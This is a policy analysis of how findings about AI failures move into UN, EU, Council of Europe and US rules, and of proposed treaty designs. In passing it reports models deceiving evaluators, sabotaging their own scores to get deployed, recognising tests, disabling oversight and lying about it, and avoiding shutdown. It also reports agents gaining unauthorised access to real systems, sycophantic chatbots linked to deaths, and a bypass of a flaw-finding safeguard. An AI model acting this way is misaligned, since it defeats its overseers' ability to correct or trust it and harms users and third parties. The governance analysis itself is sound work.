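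Two days later, Bengio spoke at a ministerial meeting of the Security Council that France had convened. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. In the Assembly's general debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier.

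This is good evidence that the subject had reached the stage of attention, but the brief was only a small part of the reason. The incident was already well known, the heads of large AI companies had been warning publicly about risk, and France had presumably arranged a ministerial meeting well before the brief came out.

Bengio asked for a shared definition of AI incidents, a common system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These are policy proposals, which the Panel is not allowed to make. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a co-chair can personally argue for a treaty, but ministers may not notice when he is no longer speaking for the other 39 members.

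Others also made the case. Sam Altman, whose company's agents were the subject of the brief, told the same meeting that the world needed fast and accurate incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed systems that would let states evaluate the most advanced models. If governments create a reporting system, it will be hard to tell whether they got the idea from the scientists or from the companies.

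The United States kept to its February position. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". However, the United States and China agreed on their own channel for AI incidents that month. The United States therefore seems to object more to the UN's role than to international cooperation in general.

### The dispute over independence

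Developing countries wanted a closer link between governments and the Panel. Many have few AI researchers, so a panel without that link may look to them like a club of experts from rich countries. Oweke, who negotiated for them, warns in his Council on Foreign Relations article that scientific bodies "lose authority and wither" if they fail to keep the balance between science and politics.

The resolution gave these countries part of what they wanted. It requires geographical balance, asks the Secretary-General to give due consideration to candidates nominated by governments, and lets governments question the Panel's co-chairs in the Assembly. It does not let governments edit drafts, which looks sensible after the years of deadlock over the climate panel's timetable.

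In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) worry more about companies than governments. All three have links to Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed a scientific panel in 2024. They object that the brief treats the break-in at Hugging Face mainly as a problem with the model, when OpenAI had failed to supervise its own test. In their view, this makes corporate misbehaviour look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from existing liability law.

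The Panel's own announcement partly answers this by saying the immediate lesson is that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But it then calls the way agents are trained the "more insidious and grave concern", so Tucker and colleagues are right about the emphasis. The Panel can't recommend policy, but it still influences policy by deciding which cause to put first. A minister who thinks the model was at fault may pay for research and testing, while one who blames the company may ask a court or regulator to act.

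Tucker and colleagues also criticize the Panel's "structural opacity". An outsider judging its independence would want to know who pays for it, what interests its members have and where they disagreed, but the resolution covers some of these better than others.

The UN must support the Panel from existing resources, and the Assembly encouraged voluntary financial contributions from states, foundations and the private sector. An AI company could therefore help pay for the body that assesses its products. Donations must be public, which is a safeguard, but the resolution sets no limit on their size or source.

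Panel members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and throughout their term. The resolution doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it includes no procedure for handling a member's conflict of interest. This seems the easiest gap to close, because a public register would not give governments any control over the Panel's conclusions.

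The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. But the resolution gives members no right to publish a dissent, so readers depend on the Panel to say when its experts were divided. Some secrecy may be justified, because a scientist whose government dislikes criticism may speak more freely in a closed meeting, and a list of named dissenters could expose members to pressure at home. The Panel could avoid most of this risk by reporting how many members disagreed, and why, without naming them.

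### A stronger design than the IGF's?

Like the IGF, the UN AI Dialogue is an open annual meeting that can't make binding rules. The two differ in what informs the meeting and what it is meant to produce.

| | IGF | UN AI Panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Expert report | None required | One a year, presented at the Dialogue |
| Recommendations | Allowed "where appropriate" | The Panel may not prescribe policy, and the Dialogue has no mandate to recommend |
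| Choice of topics | With advice from a group of governments, companies, engineers and civil society | The two co-chairs, both diplomats in 2026 and 2027 |
| Written result | Messages that record agreement and disagreement | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Next step | UN bodies are called on to take outcomes into account | Governments seek common understandings before a review |
| Future | Permanent since December 2025 | Governments may decide on it at the review |

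The AI design is stronger than the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) because governments receive one scientific report instead of the output of hundreds of sessions, and because they then have a scheduled meeting at which they must at least try to agree. In twenty years, no negotiation has been scheduled to take up the IGF's results.

The UN's AI design is weaker than the IGF's in two respects. Brazil's regulator cited a manual on community networks, and an AI equivalent would tell regulators how to license a model. That would probably count as prescriptive, in which case the Panel could not write it. The AI Dialogue also has no permanent network like the IGF's national and regional forums, although it held consultations in several regions before its Geneva meeting.

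The follow-up may also make the discussion less frank than at the IGF. Delegates in Geneva knew that a summary would go into later consultations among governments, so they had more reason to stick to their instructions. Their caution may be worthwhile if the consultations produce something, but for now delegates are as cautious as they would be in a negotiation, and the Dialogue has not produced the results that a negotiation would.

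In their read-out report, the campaigners encourage the Dialogue's co-chairs and secretariat to attend the Internet Governance Forum and consult a wider range of people there. The new co-chairs can first do so at the forum's Nairobi meeting in December.

### Preparing for May 2027

On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed those co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because they have to find wording that governments can agree on, as well as hold a meeting and describe it.

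On 5 February, before the Panel first met, ambassadors, UN officials and company representatives discussed in New York how to connect the two bodies, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). After Geneva, Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who had run part of the Dialogue, complained in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that scientists and diplomats still had "no structured way to talk to one another". They want the Panel's evidence to have a formal channel into the negotiations before May.

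Their complaint deserves attention. They led the discussions on safe AI and speak well of the process, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. But they overstate the problem a little, since the Panel's co-chairs can already meet governments in the Assembly twice a year.

The Center on International Cooperation suggests that Williams and Cha use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations and the Dialogue. Under the resolution, they could do this without a new mandate, for example by inviting Panel members to brief governments or by choosing priority areas from the report's findings. But the choice would be theirs, so a government that dislikes a finding could press them to leave it out.

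## Which findings about AI failures have reached binding rules?

The European Union already imposes legal duties based on two well-known findings about AI failures, while the UN is preparing to seek wording that every government can accept. Companies that sell the most capable models in the EU must assess whether a model could escape human control, for example by deceiving its developers, and whether it could help someone attack computer networks. A third finding, that chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear, has had much less effect on the law, even though the UN AI Panel links it to several deaths. No treaty names any of the three findings.

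### Models that deceive and recognise tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab in London, reported an attempt to train OpenAI's models not to deceive. They looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a task, in 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The o3 model took covert actions in 13 percent of cases before the training and 0.4 percent afterwards.

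In one test, evaluators gave o3 questions about dangerous subjects and told it that a high score could lead its developers to remove its knowledge of them. Bengio and colleagues reprint part of o3's written reasoning, which includes the line "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" and a guess that the task was a test.

Some of the fall to 0.4 percent may disappear outside a test. The models often recognised the tests, and covert actions became more common when the researchers removed this recognition from the models' reasoning.

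In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it, after researchers had told them to pursue a goal "at all costs". They warn that laboratory behaviour may not carry over to real use, and that experts disagree widely about whether future models could escape human control altogether. In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used stronger language, reporting that deception is "increasingly observed in practice" and that models in laboratories had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel may have had newer evidence, or just less room for caveats in a shorter text.

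A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a problem for regulators, however rare deception turns out to be in ordinary use. Sceptics can fairly object that many of these deception tests are contrived, since telling a model to pursue a goal "at all costs" encourages it to break rules.

Governments stated part of this finding early. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted the following year, repeats the phrase in recital 110 and attributes it to "international approaches". The shared phrase is good evidence that the non-binding declaration influenced the binding regulation. A recital explains a law without creating duties of its own, but the experts who later wrote the EU's code of practice cite recital 110 beside several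 of the code's commitments.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers were more specific and recognised that models might evade human oversight through manipulation and deception. The New Delhi Declaration of 2026 contains nothing similar, although the evidence for this risk was growing.

A California law of September 2025 is more exact. It requires large developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. This is only a state law, but several leading developers have their headquarters in California.

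### Chatbots that agree too much

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to support a user's beliefs, whether or not they are true. It comes partly from training, because people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them.

Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested a related effect in 2025. They trained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic, then compared each one with its original version on questions with checkable answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, the warm versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. They were also more likely to confirm a false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. The warm versions scored about the same as the originals on standard benchmarks, so a company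 relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

The experiment did not measure harm to mental health, for which the evidence is much weaker. OpenAI's data suggest that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which Bengio and colleagues calculate to be roughly 490,000 people. This doesn't show whether the chatbot made anyone ill, because some people were ill already and vulnerable people may use chatbots more. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, though chatbots may amplify delusions in vulnerable people.

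The Panel was less guarded, calling sycophancy "a systemic risk with documented consequences". It described the death of a 14-year-old boy whose mother told the US Congress that a companion chatbot had drawn him into a fantasy relationship and failed to direct him to help when he told it he was in distress. It also cited studies that found harmful responses in 9 percent of interactions. Much of its evidence on deaths comes from testimony and lawsuits, which can show that a conversation went badly wrong but not how often this happens or what else contributed. The Panel added that systems rewarded for validating their users "remain largely ungoverned".

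One binding rule is the statute on companion chatbots that California adopted in October 2025. Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Legislators acted after parents had gone to court and to the press, and months before either of the 2026 assessments appeared.

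The statute regulates what a chatbot does in a crisis, but not the training that rewards agreement. The deaths have therefore led to a binding rule, but the scientific finding about why chatbots behave this way mostly has not.

### Models that can attack networks

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in real software. In each task, an AI agent receives a program's code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best models of 2026 solved 83.1 percent of the tasks, compared with 66.6 percent for the previous generation and 22.6 percent a year earlier.

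A benchmark of known flaws is weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a whole attack, and attackers often can't see a target's code. But the Panel also gives evidence from software in use. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the Firefox browser in April 2026 while using advanced models to look for them, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

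These examples benefit Mozilla's users, which makes this finding hard to turn into a rule. A model that finds a flaw for the company that wrote the software can also find it for an attacker, but Bengio and colleagues warn that broad restrictions on such uses could slow down defenders, who need the same tools.

Their account of what attackers could do soon became outdated. In February 2026 they wrote that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a real attack from start to finish, although one company had described an intrusion in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Five months later, the agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

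At Bletchley, governments named cybersecurity among the frontier risks, but the later summits created no legal duty to address it. The UN cybercrime convention could apply to a criminal who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, though it does not require the company that built the model to test it before release.

### How the EU turned findings into duties

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act is vague about how to do this, so it provides for a code of practice that gives the details. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting of the code's safety chapter, which took nine months, according to their statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

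The resulting chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies that sign it to assess four risks for every model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The table shows how the code addresses each finding.

| Finding | What the code asks of signatories | Main weakness |
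|---|---|---|
| Models may deceive or resist shutdown | Assess the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | The company decides how much risk is acceptable |
| Models may recognise tests | Use techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations" | No known technique removes it entirely |
| Models can attack networks | Assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | Tests of single skills may miss what a model can do in a full attack |
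| Chatbots may be sycophantic | Consider risks to "public mental health" as one example among many | The company may conclude that the risk is not systemic |

The code also lists a model's "ability to know if it is being evaluated" among the possible sources of risk. It treats models as potential insiders and asks companies to guard against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". These provisions are much closer to the research than anything governments have agreed at a summit.

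Sycophancy fits the code badly, even under harmful manipulation, which Samwald and colleagues define as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that agrees with one lonely teenager doesn't meet that definition. A regulator could argue that the same behaviour repeated across millions of conversations is a risk to public health, but the company could easily dispute that. The Act itself separately bans some manipulative AI that causes significant harm, which might cover an extreme case.

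If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, it must reduce them before going ahead and, if necessary, restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI criticised developers in general for setting their own risk thresholds without standard tests or outside checks.

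Two features of the code allow new research to change what companies must do without anyone amending the law. Signatories must use evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", so a better way to catch a model hiding its abilities should become the expected one. They must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's scientific panel and other initiatives the AI Office endorses. The code lists the network of government AI institutes as an example of such an initiative, so the AI Office could make companies consider the results of the network's joint tests.

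Some of the drafters were also writing the main assessments of the research, so the group did not need a formal channel to learn about it. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups. Daniel Privitera, a vice-chair, was a special adviser on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, who chaired another group, was a senior adviser. This overlap probably influenced the text, though the Act had named loss of control and cyberattacks before any of them started drafting.

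### Who signed, and what the EU can enforce

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the list included none of the leading Chinese developers.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. The European Commission promised signatories "streamlined compliance" and said it would focus on checking whether they follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for that chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

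The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

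Four months is too short to judge whether these powers have changed how companies test for deception. The EU has moved faster on more visible harms. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, under an older law on online platforms, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Legislators then added a ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent, which took effect on 2 December. The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027. As with companion chatbots in California, rules against harms with identifiable victims passed quickly.

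### Qualified alerts

The Act also lets a panel of up to 60 independent experts formally call for action by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. A simple majority must approve the alert, which must state the facts and reasons behind it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

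An alert from the experts allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and require changes. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings the stricter duties. The Act does not oblige the Commission to use these powers. Still, the experts can do more than the UN AI Panel, since an alert can name a particular company's model and goes to an office that can act on it.

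The EU was slow to set up the panel. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models from August 2025 until its enforcement powers began a year later. But the Commission did not appoint the 60 experts until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could send alerts for the first ten months. The July 2026 overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the alert procedure but gives no example of its use.

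The panel has some protections that the UN's lacks, such as requiring members to publish their declarations of interests. But at least 80 percent of its members must come from the EU or a few closely associated European countries, which leaves no more than 12 places for the rest of the world. The panel can warn Europe of dangers, but governments in Africa and Asia have no say in what it examines.

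### A treaty that names no failures

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, adopted the first international treaty on AI in May 2024. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is open to countries outside Europe, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and then binds the states that have ratified it.

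Those states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also promote the reliability of AI systems. The treaty does not mention deception, test recognition, sycophancy or cyberattacks. Each state chooses how to deal with private companies, so a country could comply by requiring every developer to test for all four, or with much looser rules. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security.

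General wording has advantages. It won't become obsolete when a new kind of failure appears, and a human rights treaty may cover a chatbot's harm to a child more naturally than a code about systemic risk does. Governments that disagree about the science could still sign such a treaty.

A scientific finding has no effect under the treaty until a national government decides that it should. The parties will hold conferences where they can discuss new technology and recommend how to interpret the text, but the convention creates no scientific panel to bring findings to them. Experts also had little part in writing it. In early 2023 the negotiators moved the drafting into a group of states, and campaigners, academics and companies could comment only in the full sessions.

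### Why AI findings travel badly

The companies that build AI models hold most of the evidence about them. They know what the training data contained, what went wrong in development and how the model did in internal tests. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Outside scientists can't build a comparable model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell.

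The EU code partly corrects this. Before release, signatories must have outsiders evaluate a model, unless it is no riskier than an existing one or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, they must generally give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safety restrictions. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But companies' reports to the AI Office are confidential, so officials in Brussels may learn that a model deceives its testers without negotiators from other countries finding out, even though those negotiators might need the information for a treaty.

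Findings also go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* that governments received in February 2026 covered research published before December 2025, and its statement about cyberattacks was outdated by July. Rules can go out of date too. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but developers now improve models by having them compute for longer when answering a question, and a training threshold does not count those calculations. Bengio and colleagues note that this may make such thresholds less effective.

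A third difficulty is that tests can mislead in both directions. A model may score well because the answers were in its training data, or badly because it was hiding what it could do. The warm chatbots in the Oxford experiment passed their benchmarks. Outside researchers gave some other models better tools and reportedly found greater hacking ability than pre-release tests had shown. A diplomat who hears that a model "passed" learns little without knowing who ran the test, how hard they tried and whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

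Scientists sometimes have good reasons not to publish the details. A full account of a software flaw helps attackers until the flaw is fixed. The problem is worse for biological weapons, because a realistic study of whether AI helps a beginner could break national security laws or a treaty. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitutes, such as growing safe bacteria, and developers withhold some results. Governments with their own AI institutes may get a private briefing, but other governments have to trust a summary. The Panel says most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models themselves.

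### The evidence dilemma

Both 2026 assessments describe the result as an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may adopt rules that don't work and are hard to remove, but if they wait, the harm may come first. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that mistakes in this field can't always be reversed. For example, a company can't recall a model once anyone has been able to download it.

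The dilemma does not apply equally to every kind of rule. A ban on a type of model could be a serious mistake if the fear behind it proves wrong. A duty to report incidents or give evaluators access is less of a burden and produces the evidence needed for later decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the EU and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures. These can still go wrong, because companies may optimise for whatever the first rules measure.

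The word "dilemma" may also make waiting seem more reasonable than it is. Governments already have enough evidence that models can recognize tests to stop treating a clean test result as proof of safety, even if they don't know how dangerous the models are. The evidence on sycophancy is thinner, but requiring chatbots to direct suicidal people to help does not depend on proof that chatbots cause psychosis.

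### Two models suspended in a day

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models because it feared cyberattacks, but it published no evidence for this fear. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, ordering the company to stop exporting its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models and to keep foreign nationals from using them. The administration said it feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models and that people could use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

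The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it had to cut off every customer to be sure of complying, and did so the same day. BSS's *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had been on public sale for three days by then.

The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so the fullest account of its reasons comes from Anthropic, the company it restricted. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that Anthropic understood that officials believed someone had found a way around the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from looking for software flaws.

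Officials may have had technical advice. An anonymous legal expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* mentioned government testing and suggested that Anthropic might think the results were inaccurate. But no independent panel is known to have reviewed the tests, and outside scientists had no procedure for confirming or disputing the results. An EU alert would at least have required a written justification and the votes of a majority of the experts.

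The government's approach has some merit, because if the safeguard really had failed, publishing the method would have helped attackers, and a panel might have taken weeks to meet. But the need to keep the method secret does not explain why the government said nothing about other details, such as how serious the flaw was or what Anthropic had to fix. Both people who want more AI regulation and people who want less criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026). Security specialists use these models to find and repair flaws, and one warned in the Bloomberg article that a blunt restriction could slow that work.

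Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models. Under the order, a suspected failure led to a change in behaviour within a day, far faster than it could have under the EU's code or any treaty. But the order applied to two models from one company and placed no new duty on a competitor whose model had the same weakness.

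## What design would carry AI safety findings into intergovernmental rules?

Outsiders couldn't check the evidence behind the American order against Anthropic, which changed the company's behaviour within a day. The UN AI Panel's findings are public, but no government has to act on them. Since 2025 researchers have published several designs that would connect open evidence to an obligation, ranging from new rules for the Panel to a complete draft treaty. Together the designs involve six choices, some of which governments could make without the others.

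### A reply by a fixed date

Governments' duty to respond to an expert committee's recommendations needs a deadline, perhaps 90 days. Aviation has a similar rule for accidents. A state that receives a safety recommendation from another country's investigators must tell them within 90 days what action it is taking or why it will take none.

The proposals for AI mostly stop short of this. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed that a council of 40 governments vote on the Panel's annual report, but a government can approve a report and then ignore it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, set a higher standard for replies that, if applied to governments, would prevent them from just "taking note" of a finding. They ask companies, investors and ministries to state publicly who can stop a dangerous system.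 An answer counts only if it names a responsible person, gives a date, includes a number others can check, and either shows that someone has used or tested the power to stop the system or admits that nobody has.

The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so governments would need a separate committee to turn its findings into recommendations. Governments could also reply directly to the findings, for instance by saying whether they accept that models recognise when they are being tested and what they will change as a result. Such replies would fit the Panel's present mandate.

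Writing replies takes staff time, which is hardest on small ministries, though regional groups could reply jointly. Governments with large AI companies would probably object more to the principle of having to reply in writing, because a written refusal may embarrass them later. Experts might also start recommending only what they expect governments to accept. If no vote follows the deadline, governments can keep moving an item to the next agenda, as they have with white asbestos.

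### Annexes that can change within months

Most proposed AI treaties would regulate models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed limits from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal would have governments review the limit every year, and another study suggested revising such limits as often as every couple of months. Parliaments can't ratify amendments that quickly, so the limits and testing methods would have to go in an annex that can be changed without ratification.

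*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so a quick decision could still end in the same kind of deadlock as in the Rotterdam Convention.

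*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building safeguards into AI chips. It predicts that governments would renegotiate limits continuously and by some form of consensus, because a country that makes its own chips could ignore any limit it disliked. This is a realistic view of state power, but renegotiating by consensus would lose most of the speed of updating an annex.

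The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent because its members include military rivals. When its executive council recommends a technical change, the change binds all members unless one objects within 90 days. If one does, all the members decide. Governments added the Novichok nerve agents to its annex in 2019.

Under opt-out adoption, an annex would cover few of the leading AI models if the United States and China both opted out, because American and Chinese companies build most of them. A partial remedy would be to adapt the aviation rule on notifying differences, so that a state that rejected a testing method would have to say publicly which method it required instead. Legislators would still object to duties they had never voted on, and developers would object to requirements that changed halfway through a project.

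### Experts and negotiators in one group

Morse and colleagues would let governments change the experts' report only by a two-thirds vote of the council, and a government that lost the vote could add a footnote of dissent. On a council of 40, changing a sentence would take 27 votes, whereas a single government can hold up a sentence in a climate summary.

The proposal has a flaw because the council would also have to approve the whole report, by a two-thirds vote if it could not reach consensus. Fourteen governments could therefore block the report until the experts softened a passage those governments lacked the votes to amend. The UN did not create this council.

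A joint group makes more sense for writing rules than for writing findings. Experts could finish their assessment alone and then draft an annex with negotiators, much as officials and outsiders drafted the definition of internet governance together in 2005. The experts could point out, for example, that a definition of "test" would miss the trials a company runs during training.

Experts who help negotiate rules would lose some independence, since someone who has bargained over a clause is badly placed to judge later whether it works. Different experts could do the negotiating and the judging, though few countries have enough specialists for that. Diplomats may not want outsiders to watch them make concessions. Companies and campaigners would ask why only scientists had seats. Morse and colleagues propose giving each of those two groups an advisory council that would meet the experts at least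 three times a year.

### Urgent reports that trigger a meeting

Governments had no duty to meet after the Panel published its brief on the OpenAI incident. Bengio could address ministers only because France had convened the Security Council.

A Chinese academic and a Cambridge academic led the work on *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The paper proposes a more reliable arrangement, in which the UN would classify risks by seriousness with the Panel's support. Experts would discuss routine risks, while ministers or heads of government would take up the gravest. The model for emergencies is the World Health Organization (WHO) emergency committee, which the WHO's director-general convenes when a disease may threaten several countries.

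The health precedent also shows that a meeting can make ministers pay attention without making them act. The committee was divided over the new coronavirus on 23 January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later, but many governments still did little until March.

Governments would also have to define what triggers a ministerial meeting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the OpenAI incident with a list of warning signs that humans are losing control of an AI system, and counts the agent's unauthorised acquisition of resources as one of them. A treaty could oblige ministers to meet within, say, 14 days if two-thirds of an expert panel found such a sign outside a controlled test. After a few false alarms, though, ministers would send their deputies. The government whose company was at fault would probably object,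 and its objection would be reasonable if the experts had only press reports to rely on.

### Access to test results and incident reports

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* that its first brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research and an investigation by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology reported that METR's review would be short and would answer a specific set of questions instead of looking for every cause. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that evaluators everywhere depend on the goodwill of a few companies, which largely control what gets tested and what becomes public.

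A duty to report incidents would help, but companies don't always know when an incident has happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 and understood its significance only after an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A useful reporting rule would therefore also require companies to search their records.

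The proposed treaties go much further. Scholefield and colleagues want a network of government AI institutes to audit the most capable models and have the authority to pause their development. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers would have to submit all their code and data before any training run above 10^22 operations, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. To learn whether models recognise when they are being tested, governments need only the developer's results, its incident reports and a right for an independent party to repeat the test.

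Chemical weapons inspections are the boldest precedent. Any member state can demand one at short notice, and the executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. No state has ever demanded one, which suggests that governments are reluctant to accuse each other. AI companies would object to similar inspections because inspectors might leak their methods, and security agencies would suspect spying. The best argument for sharing information anyway is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, as the Panel's brief notes.

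### A public version and a confidential one

Some of these objections would weaken if each report had two versions. Scher and colleagues note that under the 1991 START treaty, which cut nuclear arsenals, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their weapons through a classified side agreement. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar division for records of companies' decisions about AI. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would read a summary. A company could classify what is in a record, but never the fact that it exists.

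A particular reason to keep tests secret is that published ones can end up in the next model's training data. The public summary could report how often a model recognised that it was being tested and whether it then behaved differently, while the confidential version held the test questions. States without access to the confidential version would have to trust the summary, and campaigners would suspect companies of using the confidential version to hide embarrassing results. Each summary should therefore list what has been withheld, why, and for how long.

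### Following one finding through the UN

In September 2025, for example, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that models recognise tests. AI agents keep improving while this finding makes its way into intergovernmental rules. In 2025, METR measured the length of the software tasks that agents could complete, defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in the most recent data. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The last column of the table gives this factor for both rates.

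| Date | What happens to the finding under present UN rules | Growth in task length since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The *International AI Safety Report* includes it | 1.6 to 2.4 times |
| July 2026 | The Panel reports it and presents its report to governments in Geneva | 2.7 to 5.7 times |
| September 2026 | The co-chairs' areas of agreement do not include it | 3.3 to 8 times |
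| May 2027 | The second UN AI Dialogue can discuss it | 7 to 32 times |
| September 2027 | Earliest start of the review of the Global Digital Compact | 11 to 64 times |

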